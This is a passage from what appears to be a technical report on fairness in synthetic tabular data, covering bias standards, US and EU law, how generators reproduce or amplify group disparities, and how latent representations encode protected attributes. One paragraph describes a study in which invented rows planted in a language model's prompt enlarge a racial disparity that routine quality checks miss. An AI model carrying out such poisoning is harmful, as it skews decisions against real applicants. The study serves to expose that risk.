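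Both documents also suggest checking the training table itself by comparing the ratio of positive to negative outcomes across groups. Equalising this ratio closes the label gap, but as the previous section showed, a classifier trained on such a table can still be unfair to real applicants.

The US-based engineers' association IEEE has its own standard, IEEE 7003-2024. IEEE (2024) says it contains processes and methodologies, including criteria for choosing validation data and guidelines on stating where an algorithm may safely be used. The working group that wrote the standard says it centres on a "Bias Profile", which IEEE presents as a tool for use throughout a system's development. Neither summary mentions a required metric, a threshold or synthetic data.

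The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted both ISO/IEC documents, as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027* (2023) and *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Their joint AI committee has also been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU AI Act. It could matter more than the other two, because once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the final text prescribes particular metrics, companies will have a strong reason to use them. The work is running late, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists the delay in preparing standards among the reasons why compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

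### The four-fifths rule and US enforcement

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion. They would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The loan classifier's ratio of 0.42 is well below 0.8. To reach that threshold, the lender would have to raise its approvals in group 1 from 72 to 138 or cut its approvals in group 0 from 400 to 210.

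The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to loans. According to Fairlearn, machine learning researchers often treat any ratio above 0.8 as fair, although the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. Even in an employment case, a low ratio is only a starting point, because the court still looks for a causal link between the employer's practice and the disparity, and the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the employer will win, either.

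Correcting a low ratio can itself be unlawful. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination. A company that changes recorded outcomes according to race before training a hiring model may face a similar challenge.

Since 2025 the US federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, which targets practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to deprioritise such cases. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to end disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds. Workers can still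 sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

New York City comes closer than the federal government to prescribing a metric. Its Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, for sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer publishes the ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use other test data, which might include synthetic applicants, and the published summary must explain where the data came from.

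### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act governs the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. The article specifies no metric or threshold. EU equality law, which prohibits indirect discrimination, sets no fixed numerical threshold either.

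The duty isn't yet in force for systems like the lender's. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the 2026 amendments delay the obligations for many high-risk systems, those listed in the Act's Annex III, until 2 December 2027. Annex III includes credit scoring.

Bias testing often requires sensitive data. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A bank can therefore test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules, but needs a specific legal basis to do the same for ethnic groups. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally provided that basis for providers of high-risk systems. Amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, replaced it with a new article.

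*Article 4a* of the EU AI Act allows the use of sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do this effectively. It also requires security measures and strict access controls, prohibits passing the data to other parties, and requires its deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The user must record why other data would not have been enough.

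Article 4a extends the old provision to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A bank that builds a generator therefore seems to be covered even if its table is never used to train a high-risk system. The European Union justifies the extension on the grounds that bias can also arise in these cases, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. EDRi counts the extension among the changes that weaken or complicate safeguards. The article gives these additional organisations a permission but does not require them to look for bias.

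### Fair generators need the protected column

A generator that penalises differences between groups has to know each training row's group. Analysts also need the group column to test whether a latent representation reveals it, and they need it for real people to test a classifier. ISO/IEC TS 12791 separates the column's use in training from its use in testing. In its example, a credit-risk model trains without the gender column, but the organisation keeps gender as metadata for bias testing. This works for an ordinary classifier, but a generator with a fairness penalty also needs the column in training.

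The AI Act's reference to synthetic data creates a circular problem. A synthetic table can stand in for real data on ethnicity only if its links between ethnicity and the other columns are accurate, and checking this requires real data. A bank could start with synthetic data from another source, but a test on that data might miss the bias, as happened in the FairGAN experiment with randomly assigned sex. A bank could cite such results in its records to explain why synthetic data would not be enough.

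The other conditions limit what happens after release. The bank can't pass on the real ethnicity column, so recipients of its table can't use that column to test their classifiers on real people. Data protection law arguably doesn't apply to a column of synthetic ethnicities if nobody can trace the rows to real people, but a generator that has memorised records could still expose someone. The AI Act's rule that sensitive data must be deleted may also conflict with good practice, since ISO/IEC recommends keeping data, where appropriate, after a system is retired so that investigators can look into past bias.

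US federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for most loans other than mortgages about their race or sex, except to test the lenders' own compliance. Analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and errors in the estimates can make a metric too high or too low. If the lender in the loan table had to use district as a stand-in for group, it would measure a repayment gap of 16 points instead of the true 30. For the rule that approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, it would measure an approval gap of 100 points instead of the true 60.

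### What a publisher can be held to

The AI Act's duty to examine data falls on the provider of the high-risk system, and New York's audit requirement falls on the employer, so a bank that only publishes a synthetic table has neither duty. Its customers may still pass these duties on to it by contract, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 offers a model for doing so. It requires a company that supplies data to disclose where the data came from or how it was generated, and the results of its quality checks, unless the law prevents it. A publisher that agrees to such terms can be held to whatever metric and margin it has announced.

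For that purpose, the safest choices are the four metrics with ISO/IEC definitions, measured on a classifier that the publisher has tested on real people's data. The ratio of selection rates is worth adding if the table may be used to train hiring tools, because US employment cases and New York's audits use it. The publisher should also state the group and outcome each figure refers to.

The other metrics in the previous section are research conventions, including predictive parity, conditional parity, counterfactual fairness and Krchova and colleagues' average over 101 thresholds. Tests for information about protected attributes in a latent representation are also research conventions. ISO/IEC describes adversarial training, in which a second model tries to predict the group, but only as a remedy for bias. TR 24027 gives no measure of how much information about the group remains after this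 training.

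## What generators without fairness controls do to group differences

A generator without fairness controls can copy a disparity already in the data. It can also produce less accurate rows for one group than for another. If people keep training new generators on synthetic rows, small errors can build up until the disparity is much larger than it was originally.

A generator that copies the data accurately can score worse on a fairness metric than one that makes errors. In the loan table, 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay, and a perfect generator keeps that gap of 0.30. A poor one might pull group 1's rate towards the overall average, to 40%. The gap then shrinks to 0.20, which looks like an improvement, but a lender who relies on the synthetic table will overestimate how many people in group 1 repay.

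### Copying

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that an accurate generator copies underrepresentation as well as differences in outcomes. If a bank's records leave out half of the applicants in group 1, its synthetic table will underrepresent that group too.

Language models can copy a disparity from a few dozen example rows. People with too little data to train a generator sometimes put example rows in a prompt and ask a pretrained model for more. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, using four open models, 20 to 100 example rows per prompt and 5,000 generated rows per setting. The share of Black people among the generated rows rose roughly linearly with their share among the examples, and the output followed the examples more closely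 when the prompt contained more of them.

The models also reproduced relationships between columns in the examples. Recasens and colleagues told the models to generate equal numbers of men and women, then raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples. High earners became more common among the generated women, while the share among generated men stayed near one half, as in the examples. In another test, the examples made high incomes more common among Black women and white men and rarer among white women and Black men. Granite-8B, one of the four models, reproduced this pattern, which a check of sex alone or race alone could miss.

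Someone who controls part of the prompt can therefore plant a disparity. In a prompt with 80 rows from COMPAS, Recasens and colleagues replaced 24 with invented Black defendants who had unremarkable records but reoffended. The label gap in the table Granite-8B generated grew from 0.13 to 0.25. A random forest trained on the synthetic rows and tested on real people had a demographic parity gap of 0.32, up from 0.12. Its macro F1, an accuracy score that gives both outcomes equal weight, fell only from 0.59 to 0.56, so a routine check of usefulness would probably miss the attack. Dropping the race column before training the classifier reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and none of the filters and instructions they tried in the prompt controlled every fairness metric.

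Planted rows can also narrow a gap. In the diabetes data, the disease is more common among older people. The planted rows described young diabetics, and the age gap in Granite-8B's table narrowed from 0.21 to 0.09.

The models also add biases of their own. Given 80 unaltered COMPAS rows, Qwen-70B produced a table with a label gap of 0.51. A classifier trained on that table had a gap of 0.34 when tested on real people, compared with 0.13 for one trained on real data. Conventional generators gave erratic results from 80 COMPAS rows. TVAE produced a label gap of 0.04, CTGAN 0.52, and a diffusion model 0.62 in the opposite direction from CTGAN's.

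### Errors that are larger for one group

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, call a generator fair if replacing real data with its synthetic data costs every group about the same amount of usefulness. For any two groups j and k, they require

|[u(f(D̃), D′ⱼ) − u(f(D), D′ⱼ)] − [u(f(D̃), D′ₖ) − u(f(D), D′ₖ)]| ≤ τ.

D is the real training table, D̃ is the synthetic one, and D′ⱼ is a test set of real people from group j. The function f is the analyst's use of a table, such as training a classifier. The function u scores the result, and τ is the largest difference the analyst will tolerate. Andrey and colleagues call a violation "disparate impact", but their criterion bears little resemblance to the ratio of selection rates that US employment law uses.

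The loan classifier from earlier sections, which the lender trained on synthetic applicants, classifies 85.7% of group 0 and 86.0% of group 1 correctly. Suppose a classifier trained on real applicants would classify 86.7% and 92.0% correctly. Using synthetic data has then lowered accuracy by one percentage point for group 0 and six for group 1. The lender can't see this difference from the first classifier's accuracies alone, because they are nearly equal.

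A perfect copy of the loan table meets this definition with τ = 0, even though its label gap is 0.30. The definition covers only the generator's errors, on the assumption that the real data are sound. Andrey and colleagues discuss several reasons why these errors can be larger for one group.

A generator may be too simple for one group's data. Suppose that in group 1, unlike in the original loan table, 50% of northerners and 25% of southerners repay, while the group's overall rate is still 30%. A generator that links district to group and group to repayment, but does not model all three columns jointly, gives both districts a repayment rate of 30%. It still matches group 0 exactly, because district makes no difference to repayment there, but 8% of the rows it generates for group 1 would have to change to match the real distribution.

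Sampling error and privacy noise also affect small groups more. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so a group one-tenth as large has about 3.2 times the error. Privacy noise is the same size for every count, so it is ten times as large relative to the smaller group. At ε = 0.1, noise of 10 in the number of repayers would shift group 0's repayment rate by 1.4 percentage points and group 1's by 3.3. However, Andrey and colleagues note that earlier research found the opposite effect with some generators.

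The search for a model's structure can also favour the majority. Greedy searches such as those in PrivBayes and AIM score each link by its benefit to the whole table, so they may omit a link that matters only for a tenth of the population, even when the model could include it.

To separate these causes, Andrey and colleagues built artificial populations with six yes-or-no columns, one of which recorded group membership. In the basic version, the two groups were the same size. In other versions, group 1 made up 10% of the population, or had more complex dependencies between its columns, or both. They drew ten populations for each version and took 40,000 records from each.

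When group 1 was small, all the methods were less accurate for it, even with little or no privacy noise. When the groups were equal in size but group 1 was more complex, MST was almost always less accurate for group 1. AIM without privacy noise handled the added complexity well when the groups were equal in size, but its disparity was larger when group 1 was both small and complex than when it was only small. AIM can represent these dependencies, so Andrey and colleagues suspect that its search chose a structure that suited the majority. Fitting a separate model to each group removed the additional disparity, which supports their explanation. With equal group sizes, privacy noise at ε = 1 made AIM less accurate for the more complex group but had no visible effect on MST, which already made larger errors because it is simpler.

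### Separate models for each group

Group-wise modelling, which fits a separate generator to each group, works with any type of generator. Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the privacy budget to count the people in each group, then fit the generators and draw rows from each in proportion to the counts. Because each person belongs to only one group, every generator can use all of the remaining 99% of the budget. But each generator is fitted to fewer records and has to estimate separately even the patterns that all groups share.

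They tested this on nearly 490,000 ACS records of Black and white people from the five most populous US states, with about ten white people for every Black person. Their main measure of error is the total variation distance, the share of rows that would have to change for two distributions to match. They computed it for every pair of columns within each group and averaged the results. They also trained classifiers to predict income, and recorded how much AUC on real people fell when synthetic data replaced real training data. Each cell of the following table gives the pairwise error and then the loss of AUC, both multiplied by 100, at ε = 10:

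| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model | 1.95 / 0.77 | 2.12 / 1.05 | 8.22 / 1.37 | 8.10 / 1.27 |
| AIM, separate models | 1.41 / 0.62 | 1.40 / 0.77 | 4.44 / 1.21 | 4.59 / 0.75 |
| MST, one model | 7.57 / 7.89 | 6.96 / 10.37 | 16.05 / 8.05 | 16.34 / 9.97 |
| MST, separate models | 4.84 / 7.30 | 5.10 / 12.65 | 7.80 / 15.91 | 7.13 / 11.58 |

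With a single AIM model, the error was about four times as large for Black people as for white people. Separate models nearly halved it. Without privacy noise they reduced it for Black men from 12.0 to 3.0. Both versions used the same records, so most of the single model's error came from sharing one model, not from a shortage of data on Black men. Part of the reason may be that AIM counted combinations of at most three columns, while a pair of columns within one of these groups involves four, because race and sex are columns too. (AIM's single model had larger errors without noise than at ε = 10, possibly because the noise-free version lacks one of the algorithm's adaptive steps.)

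At ε = 1 the benefit mostly disappeared for AIM. Separate models reduced the pairwise error for Black men only from 8.6 to 8.1, but increased the error for combinations of three columns from 16.7 to 17.9 and of four from 29.6 to 31.8. With PrivBayes, separate models still reduced the pairwise error for Black men from 16.1 to 10.8.

A higher pairwise error doesn't always mean a larger loss of AUC. With a single MST model, pairwise error was more than twice as high for Black people as for white people, but white women lost the most AUC and Black men lost hardly more than white men. Separate MST models halved the error for Black men but doubled their loss of AUC. Andrey and colleagues suggest that separate models may miss some of the relations that are most useful for predicting income. The pairwise error counts every pair of columns equally, whereas a classifier depends mainly on columns related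 to the outcome. A data owner who expects recipients to publish statistics as well as train classifiers therefore needs to check both measures. Correcting the classifier afterwards can't restore information about a group that the table has lost, even if it closes a gap in approval rates.

### Neural generators

Andrey and colleagues tested only graph-based generators, so the distributions each can represent are fairly clear. This is harder to establish for neural networks, and researchers mostly compare their output with real data. According to Bi and colleagues, a variational autoencoder with a simple bell-shaped latent distribution may blend distinct groups, and a GAN may omit a rare group. Diffusion models are not guaranteed to cover small groups either. Scores averaged over a whole table can hide such failures.

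Bhanot and colleagues found that published synthetic health data represented some groups less accurately than others. In a synthetic version of the American Time Use Survey, each age group had about the right share of the rows, but the sleep patterns of people aged 75 and over were much less accurate than those of 15- to 24-year-olds. Synthetic insurance claims on autism misrepresented females and some ethnic minorities for certain diagnoses, even though this dataset had more than 280,000 records.

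In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) compared five generators on two health datasets, running each generator 150 times on each dataset. Four are neural: TVAE, CTGAN, its variant CopulaGAN, and DECAF, a causal GAN that they ran without its fairness correction because ethnicity can matter for diagnosis. The fifth, BayesBoost, is a Bayesian network that generates extra rows for cases that are rare or hard to predict. Only BayesBoost adjusted the mix of patients, so the comparison is not purely between neural and probabilistic models.

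On the diabetes dataset of only 1,879 patients, a random forest trained on real records had an AUC of 0.951. Training on synthetic records gave 0.947 with BayesBoost, 0.900 with TVAE, 0.512 with DECAF and about 0.50 with CTGAN and CopulaGAN. Accuracy with CTGAN and CopulaGAN was nearly equal across ethnic groups because the classifiers were no better than chance for any group. Their equalized odds ratios were far from 1, with one reaching 2.17, but these ratios are weak evidence of how they would treat groups in a dataset large enough to learn from. Alattal and colleagues also left every neural generator at its default settings.

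Of the two generators that preserved the signal, BayesBoost generally came closer to equal precision and TVAE to equalized odds. With random forests, the equalized odds ratio of white patients to Asian patients, the smallest group, was 0.98 for TVAE and 1.21 for BayesBoost. Yet the TVAE table that Alattal and colleagues plot as an example contains no Asian patients. A classifier trained on such a table may still treat real Asian patients fairly, but researchers couldn't use the table to study diabetes among them.

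BayesBoost had larger disparities on the other dataset, 10,000 heart-disease records that were themselves synthetic. A random forest trained on its output was slightly more accurate than one trained on the original records (91.9% against 91.4%). But relative to Asian patients, the equalized odds ratio was 1.50 for Black patients and between 0.46 and 0.60 for patients in the "other" category, depending on the classifier. Some of these groups contain few patients, so their ratios are uncertain even after 150 runs.

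Small groups can also lose more privacy. Bi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of attacks that try to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. The attacks succeeded most often where the generator had memorised training rows, which happened disproportionately in underrepresented groups. A generator can therefore represent a small group poorly overall while copying some of its members' records too closely.

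### Repeated training

The finding that training on synthetic data amplifies bias comes mainly from *Fairness Feedback Loops* by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024). They studied chains of generators, each trained on its predecessor's output, and chains of classifiers, each trained on its predecessor's predictions. Accuracy, fairness and minority representation could all decline over successive generations, even when the original data were unbiased. On CelebA, a dataset of face images, combining both kinds of chain reduced accuracy by 15% and erased the minority group. Choosing training batches that included every group lessened the harm.

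A group can disappear even if no generator makes a systematic error. Suppose each generator exactly copies the group shares of the previous table and draws 1,000 new rows at random. A group that starts with five rows will have more in some generations and fewer in others, but once it reaches zero it can't return. The chance that it has vanished after ten generations is about 42%. For a group that starts with 300 rows, the chance is practically zero.

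Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that the degree of amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. In the loan table, a generator that draws each outcome at random, with a repayment probability of 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, preserves the gap of 0.30 on average. If it instead gives every applicant the likelier outcome for their group, everyone in group 0 repays and no one in group 1 does, so the gap grows to 1.0 after one generation.

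Later experiments on tables have mostly measured general quality. Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, regenerated Adult ten times, training each new generator only on the previous synthetic table. They scored each table by how closely its single columns and pairs of columns matched the original data:

| Generator | First generation | Tenth generation |
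|---|---|---|
| CopulaGAN | 88.9% | 49.3% |
| CTGAN | 86.3% | 57.4% |
| TVAE | 89.3% | 65.6% |
| Gaussian copula | 84.5% | 78.7% |
| Their own method | 96.4% | 95.3% |

A Gaussian copula models each column separately and then joins them with a table of correlations. The standard version fits a smooth curve to each column, while Diaz Ramos and colleagues store the column's observed distribution with some privacy noise. Sampling from this stored distribution keeps the proportion of women nearly constant. It does less to preserve the income gap between men and women, which depends on the correlations between columns. In a separate test on five datasets, classifiers trained on their method's output lost 17% of their accuracy, about twice the loss with TVAE.

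Keeping real data in the training set helps too. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that models stay stable if each generation trains on the original data plus all earlier synthetic data, or if the synthetic share is small. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), enlarging the synthetic sample each round kept a Gaussian copula stable. A bank that fits a new generator to its own customer records each year avoids the problem, unless lending decisions based on earlier synthetic tables have changed who its customers are. Recipients who have only the released table are more exposed to it.

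None of these experiments on tables tracked a fairness metric from one generation to the next. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) did so for language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies. Demographic disparities grew well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, even while the models were still improving at predicting text. If tables behave the same way, a steady quality score over several generations does not show that group differences have stayed the same.

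## How a latent representation comes to encode a protected attribute

A model can learn to represent sex, race or age without receiving those columns. The columns it does receive include proxies for them, and an encoder that keeps enough information to rebuild its input also keeps some information about the group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) defines a model as encoding group membership if a classifier can predict the group from the latent representation Z better than chance. An encoder can't add information, so Z never contains more information about the group than the input columns do together. If district is the only input from the loan table, the limit is the 0.24 bits that district and group share.

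### What training rewards

A variational autoencoder such as TVAE encodes a row x as a distribution, draws Z from it and decodes Z back into columns. In recent designs such as the one in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, transformer layers let the encoder pool evidence from many columns. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = E[−log p(x | Z)] + β · KL(q(Z | x) ‖ p(Z)).

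The first term is the reconstruction error. For tables with mixed column types, *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) uses the squared error for numbers and the cross-entropy for categories, which is large when the decoder gives the correct category a low probability. The second term is the compression penalty, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this row, q(Z | x), lies from a standard normal distribution p(Z) that is the same for every row. The penalty grows as Z varies more from row to row, so it discourages the encoder from storing information about the row in Z. The penalty is multiplied by a weight β, which is 1 in the original version.

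S appears in neither term, but Z still encodes it. Suppose the lender has ten yes-or-no columns that, like district, correlate with group. Each is "yes" for 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, and the columns are independent within each group. A decoder with no information about an applicant needs about 0.96 bits to specify each column. Given the group, it needs 0.72, which saves 0.24 bits per column. Storing the group in Z takes at most 0.88 bits, the uncertainty about the group when 30% of applicants belong to group 1. Four such columns therefore save enough to justify storing the group, and ten save 2.4 bits. The encoder is not given the group, but it can estimate it from the same ten columns.

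When β is 1, encoding information that affects only one column raises the KL penalty about as much as it lowers the reconstruction loss. An autoencoder therefore mainly encodes information shared by several columns, and sex, age and race are often related to many columns. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, plotted the latent vectors of people in the Adult dataset. Men and women were visibly separate in the plot when the model did not receive sex as a separate input and had no fairness penalty.

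Some researchers use this effect deliberately. In *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu and Wang (2022) built a variational autoencoder to estimate a protected attribute that the data owner never collected. In their experiment on Adult, they withheld sex and set aside one part of the latent vector to help reconstruct age, relationship, marital status and the income label. Another part encoded the rest of the row, and a penalty discouraged the two parts from sharing information. They then used the first part in place of sex to train a fair classifier. However, the training does not tie that part specifically to sex, so it could also represent age or type of household.

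### How weak proxies add up

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single columns, from complex proxies, which are combinations of columns, such as browsing history (an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). It also describes institutional reviews that look for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". A review that checks columns one at a time can miss a complex proxy.

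Suppose that a table has k numerical columns, each normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The group means differ by d in every column, and within a group the columns are independent. The sum of the columns then differs between the groups by kd and has a standard deviation of √k, so the groups are √k·d standard deviations apart. For two random people, one from each group, the difference between their sums, in units of that standard deviation, has mean √k·d and variance 2. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

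AUC = Φ(√k · d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The following table uses d = 0.3. Its last column shows what happens if every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.2 within each group.

| Number of columns | AUC, independent columns | AUC, correlated columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
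| 100 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

With the loan table's groups of 700 and 300, each of these columns has a correlation of only about 0.14 with group membership, which most reviewers would accept. But 25 independent columns together predict the group with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for district. Columns that are correlated with each other repeat much of the same evidence, and in this example no number of them would raise the AUC above 0.68. Real tables fall between these two cases. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, gives the combined effect of many slightly predictive columns as one reason why deleting all the proxies is usually unworkable.

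### What a tighter bottleneck discards

Whether stronger compression removes the protected attribute from Z depends on how much the attribute contributes to reconstruction compared with the rest of the row.

The linear case has an exact solution. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a variational autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder learns the principal components of the data, the directions in which rows vary most. The decoder treats some variation in each column as noise, with variance σ². A component stays in Z only if the variance along it, λ, exceeds σ². Otherwise, its latent number becomes random noise. Raising β has the same effect as raising σ².

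In the example with 25 independent columns, the difference between the groups adds variance along one direction, the sum of all the columns. With groups of 700 and 300, the variance along that direction is 1 + 25 × 0.21 × 0.3² = 1.47, compared with 1 in every other direction. An encoder with a single latent number would therefore keep the direction that best separates the groups and discard the other 24.

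If the table gains ten wealth columns that are unrelated to group and have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, those columns share a component with a variance of 5.5. The single latent number then encodes wealth, and Z no longer encodes group. Adding a second latent number restores group. Setting σ² to 1.5 would remove group even with two latent numbers, but only because the variance of the group component, 1.47, happens to be below 1.5. If the protected attribute were the strongest common factor in the table, compression would discard everything else first.

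Drawing Z at random also hides some information. With one latent number and only the original 25 columns, the best-fitting σ² is 1. The encoder's mean then predicts the group with an AUC of 0.86, but a single random draw predicts it with an AUC of only 0.70. Louizos and colleagues made their predictions from random draws instead of means because they found that the extra noise helped hide the protected attribute.

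Even a single latent number can encode a lot of information about group membership in real data. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, compressed law students' records into one number intended to measure ability. They set β to 0.5 so that the number would retain more information about each student. They concluded that it "heavily encodes" race, because a fairness correction that relied on it left 72% of the original demographic parity violation. With a version trained to be independent of race, only 1% remained. They describe estimating the number from both the features and the protected attribute, so the result is better evidence that a narrow bottleneck doesn't remove race than that a latent representation encodes race even when race is withheld from the input.

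### Coordinates, directions and nonlinear patterns

The simplest form of encoding is a single coordinate of Z that is high for one group and low for the other. An analyst can find it by correlating each coordinate with S and remove it by deleting that coordinate.

More often the information lies along a linear direction, meaning a weighted sum of several coordinates. If an encoder copied the 25 weak columns into 25 latent numbers, no single coordinate would predict the group with an AUC above 0.58, but their sum would reach 0.86. Training may also spread one characteristic over several coordinates, because rotating the latent space does not change a standard normal distribution. A coordinate in Z therefore need not correspond to anything recognisable, such as income or sex.

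A nonlinear pattern is harder to find. Suppose that one latent number is +1 in the north and −1 in the south, another is +1 for homeowners and −1 for renters, and all four combinations are equally common. If group 0 consists of the northern owners and southern renters, neither number alone predicts the group, and every weighted sum of the two has an AUC of 0.5. A decision tree that splits on district and then on housing classifies everyone correctly, because it can use the second coordinate differently depending on the value of the first.

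Louizos and colleagues found such a difference in a health insurance dataset of 147,473 records, with age as the protected attribute. With their ordinary autoencoder, both a linear classifier and a random forest could predict age group from Z better than chance. After they added a fairness penalty, only the random forest could. A linear test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. The same question arises for the embeddings of foundation models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) probes the embeddings of a small TabPFN-style model for protected attributes.

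### Age and income in a self-organising map

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, looked for withheld attributes in a self-organising map, a grid of units that each have a prototype with a value for every column. For each person's row, training finds the closest prototype and moves it and its neighbours on the grid towards that row, so similar people end up near each other. Bingham and colleagues then gave each person three coordinates: the closest unit's two grid coordinates and the distance from the person's row to that unit's prototype.

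Their survey data were answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals in five countries, from the World Values Survey, with age withheld. No question had a correlation above 0.35 with age. They also used 27,024 US census records, withholding age, income and capital gains and deleting columns that had a correlation above 0.3 with the withheld attribute. The following table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, between the distance coordinate and each withheld attribute:

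| Data | Withheld attribute | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, Canada | Age | 0.85 |
| Survey, Germany | Age | 0.73 |
| Survey, Romania | Age | 0.59 |
| Survey, China | Age | 0.58 |
| Survey, United States | Age | 0.52 |
| Census | Age | 0.83 |
| Census | Income | 0.69 |
| Census | Capital gains | 0.43 |

The five other methods, including principal component analysis (PCA) and autoencoders, reached at most 0.44, even when Bingham and colleagues searched every linear direction in the methods' output.

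A correlation like this implies a difference between groups. If a share p of people belong to one of two groups, a coordinate with standard deviation σ and correlation r with group membership has group means that differ by exactly

|r| · σ / √(p(1 − p)).

For district in the loan table, r is 0.567, σ is 0.485 and p is 0.3, which gives a difference of 0.60 between the groups, matching the known value. Any clustering or ranking based on such a coordinate inherits the difference. For Canada, Bingham and colleagues calculate a difference of 1.6σ from a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and two equal groups. However, their results table gives the correlation as 0.75, and age has more than two values. If both variables were normally distributed, splitting people at the median age would lower the correlation by about a fifth, and the difference would be about 1.2σ.

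They attribute PCA's weaker results to the fact that it keeps the components with the highest variance. Suppose the protected attribute is a weighted sum of the columns plus noise, with weight γᵢ on component i. The first K components then capture a squared correlation of Σγᵢ²λᵢ/σₛ², where λᵢ is the variance of component i and σₛ² is the variance of the attribute, so a small K loses the information in low-variance components. This is correct, but it can't explain the survey results, because Bingham and colleagues tried PCA at sizes from 2 to 50 dimensions and reported the best, and 22 components keep everything in 22 answers. A weighted sum of the Canadian answers can therefore achieve roughly 0.44 at most, and the map's 0.85 must come from a nonlinear pattern.

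That pattern depends on the choice of axis. The distance coordinate measures how badly the map fits each person, not their position on it, so the result means that people of some ages gave answers further from their nearest prototype. The other methods had no comparable coordinate, although an autoencoder's reconstruction error would have been an obvious one. The Canadian map also has about 195,000 units for 4,018 people, or nearly 50 per person, so the remaining distances may depend heavily on the details of training. When Bingham and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 0.75 to 0.25, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.62.

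The other methods scored low, but their representations may contain as much information about age. One autoencoder with 22 latent numbers reconstructed the Canadian answers almost perfectly, so its latent vectors must have kept nearly all the information about age in those answers. The best single direction had a correlation of only 0.42, but a nonlinear classifier might have recovered more. The study also covers only attributes with a natural order, so race and sex would need a different measure.

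### Giving the protected attribute to the decoder

One way to discourage the encoder from storing S is to pass S to the decoder directly, in what researchers call a conditional variational autoencoder. Storing S in Z then costs as much as before but saves nothing, because the decoder already has it. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, express this as an upper bound on the information that Z contains about S:

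I(Z; S) ≤ I(Z; X) − H(X | S) + E[−log p(X | Z, S)].

The first term on the right is the amount of information Z keeps about the row, the middle term depends only on the data, and the last is the reconstruction error when the decoder also receives S. Training that reduces both the first and last terms therefore lowers the upper bound on the information Z contains about the group.

In the loan table, an encoder that takes both group and district as input could store only whether each applicant lives in their group's more common district. This is true of 80% of group 0, who live in the north, and 80% of group 1, who live in the south, so it doesn't help predict an applicant's group. The decoder can combine it with the group, S, to recover the exact district. An encoder that doesn't receive the group can't compute this, so it has to store the district itself for the decoder to recover it, and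 the district predicts the group with an AUC of 0.80. Louizos and colleagues give S to both the encoder and the decoder. Moyer and colleagues give it only to the decoder, so that a user can encode new people without knowing their group.

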